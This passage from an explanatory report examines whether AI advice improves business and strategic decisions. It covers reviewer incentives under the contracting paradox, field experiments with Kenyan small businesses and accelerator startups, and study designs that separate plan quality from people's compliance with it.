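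Because the design's settings run from complete AI control to complete human control, the best setting can't do worse on average than either of them, but finding it takes many trials. The researchers tried about 40 values of ε, with 400 games for each. Choosing the best value after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its advantage, so the small lead over the AI is less certain than the large lead over unaided people. A firm that enters two markets a year could never run enough trials to tune the system this way.

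Straitouri and colleagues describe their task as a toy game and warn that the result may not generalise. A board could still borrow the idea by having the AI rule out clearly bad plans and then choosing from the rest. This would be dangerous if the AI lacked important facts. An AI that had not been told why the oven maker needed a trial might rule out the trial as too slow, and the board could not then choose it.

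### Why careful review gets more expensive

Bastani and Cachon's analysis showed that rewarding people for careful checking costs more as the AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer 100 euros in time and effort and catches every error, and each missed error costs the firm 200,000 euros. The firm can see whether the final plan was right but not how carefully she worked, so it pays her a fixed sum for each correct plan. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises her chance of being paid by 10 percentage points. The payment must therefore be at least 1,000 euros to make her effort worthwhile, and this minimum rises as the AI's errors become rarer.

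| AI's error rate | Average saving from a check | Payment needed per correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20,000 | €1,000 |
| 2% | €4,000 | €5,000 |
| 1% | €2,000 | €10,000 |

At an error rate of 1%, a check saves the firm 20 times the value of the reviewer's effort. But to get her to check, the firm would have to pay her five times what the check saves, because she would still collect the payment 99 times out of 100 if she approved everything unread. In this example, paying for checks stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 2.2%, the square root of 100 ÷ 200,000.

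The firm might even prefer the less accurate AI. It loses an average of 2,000 euros per plan if the AI is wrong 1% of the time and nobody checks, but pays only 1,000 if the AI is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches every error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative lists this choice as one of three rational responses to the paradox, along with limiting or delaying the use of advanced AI, and relying on it completely and accepting occasional failures.

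Yin and colleagues show that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct results, the payment needed grows at least as fast as 1 ÷ *p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules may slow this growth, but as long as pay depends only on accuracy, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero. A bonus for each error caught could cost less overall because the firm would rarely pay it. But the firm would have to confirm that each error was real, which is hard if it never carries out the rejected plan.

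These results come from a mathematical model that assumes reviewers care only about money and effort, and that the firm cannot fine them. Real managers also care about their reputations and may fear dismissal. Participants in the inventory experiment improved on the AI even though their grades did not depend on doing so, but that AI left them plenty to correct, and it is harder to stay alert when 99 plans in a row are sound.

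People's beliefs about the AI matter as well as its true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when workers misjudge how capable an AI is and adjust their effort to match. If the director thinks the AI is wrong once in a hundred times when it is wrong once in twenty, she will check too little, even if the firm sets her pay correctly for the true rate.

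Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying people to find them. If the firm plants an error in 5% of plans and pays 2,000 euros for each one found, a reviewer earns an average of 100 euros per check, which covers her effort however rarely the AI itself is wrong. The firm therefore pays about 100 euros per plan, compared with 10,000 under the earlier scheme. This method suits work with thousands of similar items, such as labelling images. A firm with few strategic plans could instead plant several false statements in one long document, provided it removed them before the board voted. The false statements would also have to resemble the AI's real mistakes, or reviewers would learn to find only the planted ones.

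Another remedy is to use AI whose failures people can predict. Suppose an AI is wrong in 2% of plans, but all its mistakes fall in the one plan in ten that depends on the firm's own staff. The error rate in those plans is then 20%. The firm can check only those plans, which cuts the average cost of checking from 5,000 euros per plan to 500. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative likewise advises firms to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, and to have people decide when to trust it instead of monitoring everything.

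### When review is likely to help

Human review can correct an AI-written plan only if the reviewer can detect its errors. Most people in the everyday-task experiment did not notice that the itinerary was wrong, although they had the correct requirements in front of them. A strategic plan is even harder to check as a whole, but a firm could make parts of it easier to check by requiring the AI to list every assumption, its source, and what would change if it were false. The director can call to check whether two service engineers will move to Poland, but cannot check a forecast of Polish bread consumption in ten years that way.

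The reviewer should also know something relevant that the AI doesn't. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and others, in which small human changes to computer forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large changes tended to improve them. One likely reason is that people make small changes out of habit and large ones when they have new information. This suggests that reviewers should change a plan only if they can name the fact behind the change. It is often safer to give that fact to the AI and have it revise the plan, since the budget and schedule may need to change too. The director can then check whether the revision dealt with the problem.

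Even a well-informed reviewer needs time to check the plan and a reason to do so. If a director receives a 60-page plan the night before the board meets, her approval adds little protection against mistakes. She would do better to spend two hours checking the three assumptions that could lose the most money if they are wrong, or to ask the board to postpone the vote.

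## Do AI-advised businesses get better results?

Most experiments on AI planning score a plan, a forecast or a choice, and end before anyone acts on it. Two field experiments tracked the revenue of real businesses. In one, small-business owners in Kenya received advice from an AI system. In the other, startups that already had AI tools learned where in their business to use them.

### 640 small businesses in Kenya

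Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran the Kenyan experiment in 2023 and published it in Management Science as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year. About two-thirds farmed or sold food or clothes. Monthly profits averaged about 19,600 shillings (120 dollars).

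The researchers randomly assigned 322 owners to a GPT-4 assistant they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number for more on one of them. The researchers warned these owners that the advice might be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about what to follow.

The other 318 owners received links to business-training guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research suggested that sending people such guides has almost no effect, so they served as a placebo. Because both groups got something meant to help them, neither had much more reason than the other to please the researchers by reporting good figures. But 38% of the control group had said beforehand that they used ChatGPT at least once a week, so the experiment measures what a tailored assistant added to whatever help owners already had.

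Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the assistant was introduced and four in the two months or so afterwards. Almost all owners (97%) completed every survey. The researchers counted a closed business's revenue and profit as zero and combined the four measures into one index.

Of the 319 owners in the AI group who answered at least one later survey, 281 (88%) sent the assistant a message. Half of these users sent no more than eight or nine messages, so many had only a brief exchange with it. The estimates below cover everyone who had access, including those who never used it.

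| Owners | Effect of access to the assistant | p-value | p-value corrected for several tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None detectable | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Weaker half before the experiment | Nearly 10% worse | below 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Stronger half before the experiment | Over 15% better | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gap between the halves | Over 0.20 standard deviations | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The loss among weaker owners and the gap between the weaker and stronger halves are fairly solid results. The researchers registered the comparison by earlier performance in advance. They also registered comparisons by gender and previous ChatGPT use, which showed no clear difference. The gain among stronger owners could more easily be due to chance, because a few businesses earned far more than the rest and made that group's results more variable.

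The experiment detected no average effect, but it could have missed a real one. In a 2024 working paper on the experiment, Otis and colleagues estimated the average effect at 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. Given how much results varied in the control group, that interval corresponds roughly to anything from a 7% loss to a 19% gain. A trial this precise has an 80% chance of detecting an average gain only if it is about 19% or larger. To detect a 5% gain as reliably, the researchers would have needed about 9,000 businesses.

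The results also depend on how the researchers measured performance. They had planned to calculate the index both in shillings and on a nearly logarithmic scale, which comes closer to measuring percentage changes. The second version gave weaker results. Otis and colleagues argue, reasonably, that such scales exaggerate changes near zero and give different answers depending on the unit of currency. Still, the finding is less secure than if both versions had given similar results.

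The owners reported all the figures themselves. If using an assistant led them to keep better records, their reported profit could change with no change in actual profit, and the placebo guides would not correct for that.

### Similar advice, different choices

In the BCG experiment, the consultants who started out weakest gained the most from GPT-4. The Kenyan result was the opposite, so Otis and colleagues examined the messages for an explanation. They found little difference in what the stronger and weaker halves asked or in what the AI told them.

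| Among owners who used the assistant | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Average messages sent | 18.7 | 15.5 |
| Average words per question | 13.4 | 14.5 |
| Average suggestions received | 22.3 | 26.7 |
| Median suggestions received | 15 | 15 |
| Average words per answer | 168 | 166 |

The researchers also sorted 1,450 business questions and their answers by topic, and the mix was similar in both halves. According to the working paper, a computer model could not predict from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to. With fewer than 300 users, such a model could miss subtle differences, and sorting by topic does not measure how good the questions were. But any large difference in the advice would probably have shown up.

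Next, Otis and colleagues compared the advice with the changes owners reported. Surveys had asked owners in both groups to describe new products, services and ways of working, and to name the change that had affected their business most. Owners were more likely to use a word in their descriptions if it had appeared in the AI's answers to them. This proves little by itself, because a milk seller would probably mention milk both when asking the AI for advice and when answering the survey, even if the advice had no effect.

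To deal with this, the researchers adjusted for the words in each owner's questions. The AI's only information about an owner was what the owner had typed, so if two owners asked the same thing and got different answers, a matching difference in what they did afterwards should come from the answers. After the adjustment, a word in the AI's answers was still 2.8 percentage points more likely to appear in the description (95% interval 2.3 to 3.3). The figure was 2.6 points for the weaker half and 3.4 for the stronger half.

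So owners in both halves seem to have acted on the advice, unless they only borrowed its vocabulary. The adjustment also relies on word lists, which capture a question's topic imperfectly. For example, it treats "price" and "discount" as unrelated. The researchers therefore prefer a second method that compares meanings, and in the working paper it also showed a link between advice and action.

The researchers attribute the difference between the halves to which suggestions they chose. Weaker owners with the assistant turned more often to generic measures such as discounts and advertising. Stronger owners reported changes that fitted their own business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. Stronger owners with the assistant also used about 20% more uncommon words, such as "detergent" and "headphones", than those without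 it. Weaker owners showed no such increase, though this difference between the halves could be due to chance.

The figures on discounts and advertising support the account less well than they appear to. The table shows the share of owners whose descriptions contained words such as "discount", "offer" or "free". The figures for owners with the assistant are adjusted for description length.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
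|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

The assistant made weaker owners more likely to mention discounts and advertising, but only about as likely as stronger owners, and the stronger owners without the assistant mentioned them most of all. Discounts and advertising therefore can't be bad for business in general. If they did the damage, it must be because the weaker owners used them in the wrong shops or in the wrong way, which a word count can't show. The word count also treats an owner who "offers" repairs or "reduces" inconvenience as a discounter.

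Two conversations that the researchers published in full illustrate the kind of judgement that may have mattered. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant's suggestions included bulk discounts and loyalty points. Later the seller asked what else to stock and chose other dairy products from the assistant's list. When the seller reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers disliked the new products, the assistant suggested cheese.

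The other owner, from the stronger half, ran a fast-food stall beside a minibus terminus. The assistant recommended unusual dishes, but the owner objected that they would cost more to make and that the customers had little money. It also recommended asking customers for their opinions, and the owner pointed out that many were passengers passing through. The owner tried one special meal, found the returns "quite fair", and asked whether to change the whole menu. The assistant advised introducing new dishes one at a time.

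The fast-food owner checked the AI's ideas against facts the AI did not have, while the milk seller seems to have discovered the problems only after stocking the goods. But researchers picked these two conversations out of 281, and the milk seller may have just had bad luck with yoghurt.

The evidence that owners' choice of advice *caused* the gap in performance is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned access to the assistant, but owners decided what to implement. An owner may offer discounts because sales have already fallen, or thank the AI in a survey because business happens to be good. Stronger owners might also have had more money or better locations, so the same suggestion helped them but not others. Nobody scored how good each suggestion was for the business that received it, so the researchers can judge how well owners told good advice from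 bad only by their business results.

The explanation has also changed. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that weaker owners did worse because they sought help with harder tasks. In the published version, they report no meaningful difference in the questions owners asked and point instead to which advice the owners chose. To find the cause, the researchers had registered seven sets of survey questions in advance, about topics such as management practices and innovation, but the answers showed no consistent pattern. The new explanation fits more of the data than the old one, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results, and nobody has yet tested it on a new group of owners.

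According to a Columbia Business School article, Holtz, one of the researchers, nevertheless thinks people need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI advice. He also says there is some evidence that human coaches can help those who lack it. His view loosely fits the hint in the food-waste experiment that experienced managers gained more from AI agents than others did.

### 515 startups that all had AI

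The second experiment had much more encouraging results, but it tested something different. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an INSEAD working paper, Kim, Kim and Koning argue that firms struggle to find where AI creates value in their work, which they call the "mapping problem". They studied 515 startups in an online accelerator, a training programme for young companies, in late 2025.

In *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau reports that every startup received access to leading AI models, about $25,000 in credits and partner tools, and three hours of technical training a week. The two groups of startups differed only in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. One group, of 260 startups, covered standard topics in entrepreneurship, such as describing the ideal customer and testing an idea cheaply. The other 255 studied how particular companies had reorganised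 their work around AI. One such company, FazeShift, had an eight-step process for collecting payments, in which clerks copied data between programs. It replaced this with an automated sequence that left people to deal only with the exceptions.

The study compared two kinds of human teaching, and all the founders had AI. It therefore measures how much it helps to know where to use AI, but not whether AI gives good strategic advice or whether firms with AI do better than firms without it.

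| Outcome | Difference for startups that studied AI reorganisation |
|---|---|
| AI uses found | 44% more (8.8 against 6.1) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of having paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The abstract gives these estimates without margins of error, but the published figures allow a rough calculation for one of them. The share of startups with paying customers was 11 points, or 18%, higher than in the control group, which implies about 72% against 61%. With some 255 startups in each group, the 95% interval for the difference is about 3 to 19 points. The gain was probably real, but it could be small.

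The revenue figure is harder to interpret because the gains were largest among roughly the top tenth of startups by revenue, or about 25 of the 255. Only about a third of the startups had any revenue when they joined, so we can't say that the typical one doubled its sales.

If the researchers had simply compared average revenue in the two groups, and the standard deviation of revenue were three times its average, a ratio of 1.9 would have a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 3.2. If the standard deviation were five times the average, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 4.5, which includes the possibility of no gain. These standard deviations are hypothetical, and adjusting for earlier revenue would narrow the intervals. But young companies' revenues often vary this widely, and a few large contracts can change a whole group's average.

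The trial's public registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), gives further reasons for caution. It lists three main outcomes: the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and survival six months after the programme. Revenue and demand for capital are secondary outcomes. The working paper appeared in March 2026, too early for the survival figures. The registration also counts 585 enrolled ventures and describes random assignment as already done, so about 70 were missing from the later analysis. That would bias the comparison only if the workshops influenced which ventures were missing, and the nearly equal size of the two groups gives no sign of it.

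"Capital sought" is also easy to misread, because it measured what founders said they expected to need, not what investors gave them. One case study described Ranger, a software-testing company that put off raising outside money until late in its growth. Founders who had just heard this story may have asked for less because they had become more efficient, or because the workshop had presented asking for less as clever. Similarly, people who have spent weeks hearing about uses of AI may get better at recognising and reporting their own uses.

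The researchers also estimated that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%, according to Buteau. This calculation assumes that the workshops affected revenue only by increasing the number of uses of AI. But the case studies also covered product testing, staffing and funding, so founders could have earned more by making business changes that weren't counted as uses of AI.

In both experiments, AI seems to help the best businesses and do little for the others, but the studies define "best" differently. Otis and colleagues divided owners by how well they were doing before the experiment. Kim, Kim and Koning found the largest differences among startups with the highest revenue afterwards, which may not have stood out at the start. Nielsen, in *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, reports that the gains did not go mainly to startups that were already ahead or to founders with technical training.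 The startup experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that only businesses that are already strong can benefit.

### What revenue reveals about decisions

Both experiments assigned the help at random, so if the groups are large enough, a difference in revenue between them comes from the help. The help may still have affected revenue in some way other than by improving decisions.

Faster work, rather than better decisions, could explain the results of the startup experiment. Almost all the additional tasks were internal, such as building the product, and founders did no more selling or pitching than before. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a startup that automated classification, compliance checks and bid pricing without hiring technical staff, and went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme.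 Its founders may have made the strategic choice they would have made without AI, and carried it out months sooner. Many startups also found new uses for AI in strategy itself, but the experiment's design doesn't separate the value of those uses from the value of quicker programming.

The losses in Kenya are better evidence about decisions than the gains among startups. The assistant could not serve customers or build products, and owners were free to ignore it. If access to it made some businesses do worse, their owners must have acted differently, either by following its advice or by spending time on it that they needed elsewhere. Poor advice seems the more likely explanation, because a median of eight or nine messages would have taken little time.

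Revenue can also rise because of a bad decision. Suppose a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells 100 a month at 100 shillings each, which brings in 10,000 shillings and a profit of 2,000. The owner cuts the price to 90 shillings, and monthly sales rise to 130 items. Revenue increases by 17% to 11,700 shillings, but profit falls by 35% to 1,300. At the new price, the shop would have to sell 200 items a month to make the same profit as before.

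Otis and colleagues combine revenue and profit in one index, so a price cut like this one could raise revenue while lowering profit. The main result for the startups is for revenue alone. Revenue is a sensible measure for young companies, since many lose money on purpose while they grow, but it doesn't show whether the extra sales were worth making.

Both experiments were also short. The Kenyan owners had the assistant for about two and a half months, and Buteau gives the startups' measurement period as ten weeks. A discount costs money on the first day and may win loyal customers only after a year. For the Swedish oven maker, ten weeks would cover the cost of the distributor trial in Poland but none of the orders that might follow, so the better decision would look worse. If the director had instead cancelled the training of new engineers, the firm's profit would rise at once and fall later.

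### Newer models and larger firms

The Kenyan assistant ran on a model from early 2023, and its advice was often generic. Its instructions were to learn about the business before making suggestions, but in the two published conversations it nearly always skipped that step and produced a list. A model from late 2026 would probably ask more questions, keep track of earlier setbacks and offer fewer poor ideas. Owners who choose badly would then have fewer poor ideas to act on, and the weaker half might gain instead of losing. The startup experiment uses recent models, but it can't confirm this because both groups had them.

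Research on business owners has not yet established whether AI advice improves business results. The 2026 review *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* describes the field as fragmented, with studies that each examine a single outcome such as idea quality, efficiency or overconfidence.

Neither experiment included large organisations. Many of the Kenyan owners ran small shops, stalls and farms, and the median startup had a team of four. The experiment at Procter & Gamble, a far larger company, did not measure business results. In a small business, the person who takes the AI's advice usually also carries it out, and can quickly drop it if customers complain. In a company with a board, a budget cycle and several thousand employees, more people can reject a bad recommendation, but it is much harder to reverse once adopted.

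## How to design a study that separates plan quality from compliance

Researchers could not tell from the revenue figures from Kenya whether the weaker owners received poor advice or chose badly from decent advice, because nobody had scored the suggestions. A study can separate these explanations by controlling the quality of the advice and recording what people do with it.

### Why accuracy and compliance are not enough

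Suppose a share *p* of an AI's recommendations are good, and people adopt a share *a* of the good ones and a share *b* of the bad ones. When they reject a recommendation, they decide for themselves and are right with probability *h*. Their accuracy with AI is then

accuracy = *p*[*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*h*

When the recommendation is good, people are right if they adopt it, and right with probability *h* if they don't. When it is bad, they can be right only by rejecting it and finding a good plan themselves. The formula simplifies by assuming that adopting a good plan always succeeds and adopting a bad one always fails. It also assumes that people decide as well after rejecting a recommendation as they would have without seeing it.

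The table applies the formula to people who are right 60% of the time on their own (*h* = 0.60).

| Good recommendations (*p*) | Good ones adopted (*a*) | Bad ones adopted (*b*) | Overall compliance | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 80.4% |
| 40% | 90% | 70% | 78% | 49.2% |
| 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 85.2% |
| 80% | 78% | 78% | 78% | 75.6% |

People behave identically in the first two rows, but a study would find a gain of 20 points with the better AI and a loss of 11 with the worse one. For these people, AI help has no net effect when *p* = *bh* ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *bh*], or about 0.54. If they adopted only 30% of the bad recommendations, this threshold would fall to 0.33. If they adopted good and bad recommendations equally often, the AI would help only if it were right more often than they are without it.

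Compliance is just as hard to interpret. It is 78% in each of the last three rows, while accuracy ranges from 49% to 85%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. The range is so wide because the example has only two possible answers, so people who reject a wrong recommendation automatically choose the right answer, whereas a board that rejects a bad plan still has to find a good one.

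Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that two aids can raise accuracy equally, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them overrule more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore need to report *a* and *b* separately, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also recommends. In one of its studies, people who saw written explanations from a language model often agreed with correct predictions but recovered from wrong ones least often. Those differences could have been due to chance, but an accuracy score alone would not have shown them.

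### A first plan, then good or flawed advice

A study of market entry could use several dozen invented companies like the Swedish oven maker, each with a file of accounts, sales reports and notes from staff. Before seeing any advice, managers would read a file and write a plan stating whether to enter the market, how, with what budget and when to stop. They would also estimate the chance of success. These first plans give *h* and let the researchers see what the advice changed.

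The most informative cases are those in which either the manager or the AI was right at first, but not both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases by whether the manager then keeps her answer or switches to the AI's. If she was right and the AI was wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). If she was wrong and the AI was right, she can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep her answer (incorrect self-reliance). Researchers can then calculate how often she was right to keep her answer and how often she was right to switch.

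Asking managers to write a first plan has drawbacks, however. Schoeffer and colleagues note that in many real decisions people don't form their own answer before seeing the AI's, and that people may cling to whatever they wrote first. The researchers could have a random half of the managers skip the first plan. If those managers adopt more flawed advice than the others, writing a first plan itself offers some protection.

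For each company, the researchers also prepare two versions of the AI's plan, and a computer randomly chooses which one each manager sees. The versions should match in length, style and apparent confidence. In the Polish case, the good version might propose the distributor trial. The flawed version might propose the same trial but tie the firm to that distributor for five years, which the cash forecast in the file rules out. Other flawed versions should leave out a fact, such as that the distributor also sells a rival's ovens, so that the study can detect errors of omission too.

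Since the two versions differ only in the planted error, the gap between *a* and *b* measures discrimination. If the researchers instead sorted an AI's ordinary recommendations into good and bad, the bad ones might also be bolder, and managers might reject them for that reason. The experiment on plans for everyday tasks had a similar weakness, because its flawless and flawed plans were for different tasks.

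Errors that researchers invent may be easier to spot than those AI makes. A better method is to have a model write a few hundred plans, test them in a simulation, and use those that fail for a clear reason. Some experts with plenty of time should also try to find each error from the file. If they can't, a manager who adopts the plan has not been careless.

The planted errors also determine *p*, so the study can't show how often a real AI gives good advice. It estimates *a*, *b* and *h*, and the researchers have to find *p* by scoring unaltered AI plans. When a stronger model appears, they can score its plans without recruiting anyone and use the formula to predict how well people would do with it. The prediction assumes that people treat the new model's advice as they treated the old one's. But people who meet many errors may become warier, so the study should also vary the share of flawed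 plans between groups.

### With and without the freedom to depart

Some managers should be free to change or reject the AI's plan, while others have to submit it as written. Crossing this freedom with the quality of the advice gives four groups. With *a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.70 and *h* = 0.60, as in the first two rows of the earlier table, their accuracy would be:

| | Must use the AI's plan | May depart from it |
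|---|---|---|
| Good plan | 100% | 96% |
| Flawed plan | 0% | 18% |

The left column shows the quality of the plans separately from compliance. Freedom to depart from the plan lowers scores by 4 points when the plan is good and raises them by 18 when it is flawed. If 80% of plans are good, the two effects almost cancel, and freedom raises the average score by 0.4 points. If only 40% are good, it raises the average by 9.2 points, but people with this AI would still do worse than people without it.

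If somebody else carries out the plans, the researchers don't need managers for the left column, because they can run the AI's plans unedited, which also gives them the AI-alone arm. In the first table, this arm would score 80% in three of the rows. The people in the first row barely improve on that and those in the last row do worse, although all three groups do much better than people without AI. Without this arm, researchers would count all three as successes.

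Some crossed designs do not separate plan quality from compliance. Camuffo (2025), in *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, registered an experiment with 12 groups. It crossed the type of help (none, ChatGPT running on OpenAI's o3-mini, or the agent system Aristotle) with the difficulty of the problem (easier or harder) and the number of theories participants could write (one or several). This design can show whether AI helps more on hard problems, but it can't show whether people would have accepted worse advice just as readily, because it did not vary the quality of the advice.

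### Running every plan

A manager may rescue a weak plan by working hard or carry out a strong one badly. The same executor should run every plan, including those that people rejected, so that differences in execution don't affect the scores.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, measured plan quality and compliance separately, using research ideas as the plans. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea in a field of the researcher's choice, written either by a human expert or by an AI system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The researchers did not know the source of their idea, and spent an average of 103 hours testing it and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method, and had to list every change. Reviewers, who did not know the source of the ideas either, scored the papers and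 rated how faithfully each project had followed its idea. Faithfulness was almost the same, at 6.4 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.5 for human ones.

Before testing, the AI's ideas had an average overall score of 5.4 and the human ideas 4.6. After testing, the AI's ideas averaged 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The AI's scores fell significantly more, and the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. These were ideas about language technology rather than strategies, but the result is a good reason to carry out plans before deciding which are better.

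For strategy, a simulation can do the same job in minutes. heise online's *AI as boss* describes an experiment at the University of Cambridge's business school in which 344 students and bank managers ran a car company in a simulated American market, and so did GPT-4o. The AI beat the people on many measures but coped badly with unexpected events. A simulation without such events would have made the AI look much better. If chance plays a part in a simulation, researchers should run each plan many times and average the results.

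Managers may work less hard on a plan that an AI wrote. A fixed executor also removes this effect, which may matter in practice. To measure it, the researchers can randomly assign another group of managers to carry out their own final plans in the same simulation, and compare their results with the fixed executor's results on the same plans.

Human judges who have to score part of a plan should see every plan in the same format, with no sign of who wrote it. Even then, experts may agree only weakly. Software should also log what the manager does with each step of the AI's plan, and whether she opens the document that contradicts the plan. Suppose two managers each keep nine of the plan's ten steps, but one deletes the flawed step and the other deletes a harmless one. Both have a compliance rate of 90%, but only the first has found the error.

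### How far people move towards advice

When advice is a number, researchers often measure its influence by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

If the director expects to sell 100 ovens in Poland, the AI forecasts 200, and she settles on 150, the weight on the AI's advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the AI, 1 if she adopts its figure, and negative if she moves her estimate away from it.

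The measure is unreliable when her first forecast is close to the AI's. If the AI had forecast 102 ovens and she moved to 105 for some other reason, the weight would be 2.5. If the AI had also forecast 100, the weight would be undefined. The measure also doesn't show whether she was right to move. A weight of 0.5 is sensible if she and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, but it is too high if the AI's figure is a planted error.

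Plans written in prose raise a further problem because there is no scale for measuring the distance between them. Comparing the wording of a manager's first plan, the AI's plan and her final plan can mislead, because she may copy the AI's paragraphs but keep her own decision, or keep her own text but change "build" to "test". It is better to break each plan into its main choices, such as route, budget and timing, and look only at those on which she and the AI first disagreed. Her switch rate is the share of those choices on which she adopts the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses this measure for simpler decisions, and adds how often people switch when the AI is wrong and how often they fail to switch when it is right. The switch rate can also mislead if the choices depend on one another. A manager who adopts the AI's cautious budget but keeps her plan to build at once may end up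 with a worse plan than either original.

### The effect of an offer and the effect of use

In most field experiments, researchers can randomly offer people an AI system but can't make them use it. Comparing everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not gives the effect of the offer. Under certain conditions, the effect on users follows:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ (share using AI with the offer − share using it without)

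If the offer raises decision quality by 3 points and 60% of people take it up, the effect of use is 5 points (3 ÷ 0.6). This assumes that nobody uses the AI without the offer and that the offer doesn't affect the 40% who ignore it. If the offer makes those people think harder about strategy and improves their decisions by 1 point, they account for 0.4 of the 3 points, and the effect on users is about 4.3. If instead 10% of the control group use the same AI privately, the effect of use is 6 points (3 ÷ 0.5), because the offer raises use by only 50 percentage points.

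The same reasoning does not work for adoption, because a manager who rejects a plan has still read it. She may turn down the AI's distributor trial but learn from the plan that Polish bakeries buy most of their ovens in spring. Suppose researchers randomly show managers a good plan, which improves decisions by 4 points on average, and 40% adopt it. Dividing 4 by 0.4 gives an improvement of 10 points per adopter. But if those who reject the plan also improve by 2 points each, adopters improve by only 7 points on average.

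An AI's plan can also do harm when a manager rejects it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically that people may respond too strongly to a recommendation if they treat it as the default and expect to be worse off if they depart from it. A doctor, for example, may fear the consequences of deviating from a recommended procedure. Similarly, a manager may reject the AI's plan but choose something close to it because that is easier to defend.

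*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) likens recommendations to this kind of random offer. With some further assumptions about how people respond, it divides decisions into those in which people comply and those they make actively. In an online experiment, people did better with recommendations designed to add to what they knew than with ones designed to replace their decision. To measure the effect of merely seeing a plan, researchers can have some managers read it without the option to adopt it, and compare their decisions with those of managers who never saw it.

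### Decisions that hide their own results

Outside a simulation, a decision often determines which outcomes can be observed. A firm that stays out of Poland never learns what it would have earned there. Courts have the same problem with bail decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) worked out how much researchers can learn despite this problem.

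In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to release people after arrest or require them to deposit money first. A computer randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk score and a recommendation. The score came from a fixed formula based on age and criminal history, not from a language model. For 1,891 first arrests, the researchers recorded the judge's decision and whether the person later missed a court date or committed a new crime.

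Researchers can see the judge's mistake when someone who is released commits a crime, but not when the judge demands bail from someone who would have behaved well. Because the computer chose the cases at random, the groups with and without the score should contain about the same share of people who would have behaved well after release. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 600 people who behave well, and with it, 630. The judge must then have imposed unnecessary bail on about 30 fewer people in the group with the score, even though nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well. The researchers can therefore calculate the change in total mistakes, but not the total.

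The experiment had no AI-alone arm, but the researchers knew what the score recommended in every case. Results were missing only for people whom the score would have released but the judge did not, about 9% of cases decided without the score and 7% of those decided with it. The researchers calculated upper and lower limits on how well the score would have done by itself by assuming the best and worst possible behaviour from those people.

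The judge's decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of cases when the recommendations were hidden and 75% when they were shown. Showing them did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and so would following Llama 3, an open language model from 2024. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method.

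The comparison also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the researchers could conclude that the judge did better than the score only if one unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongful release. A firm similarly has to weigh the loss from entering a bad market against the profit missed by staying out of a good one.

A bank could use this method for business loans, or a retailer for new shops, since both make thousands of similar yes-or-no decisions. It suits acquisitions and market entries less well, because few firms make enough of them. The method also requires that the advice affect results only through the decision. This is plausible in court if the arrested person doesn't know whether the judge saw the score. In a firm, an AI-written plan may also affect results in other ways, such as by giving staff a better schedule or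 weakening their commitment. Two firms that both decide to enter Poland could then get different results because one had used AI.

### Too much trust, or trust in the wrong cases

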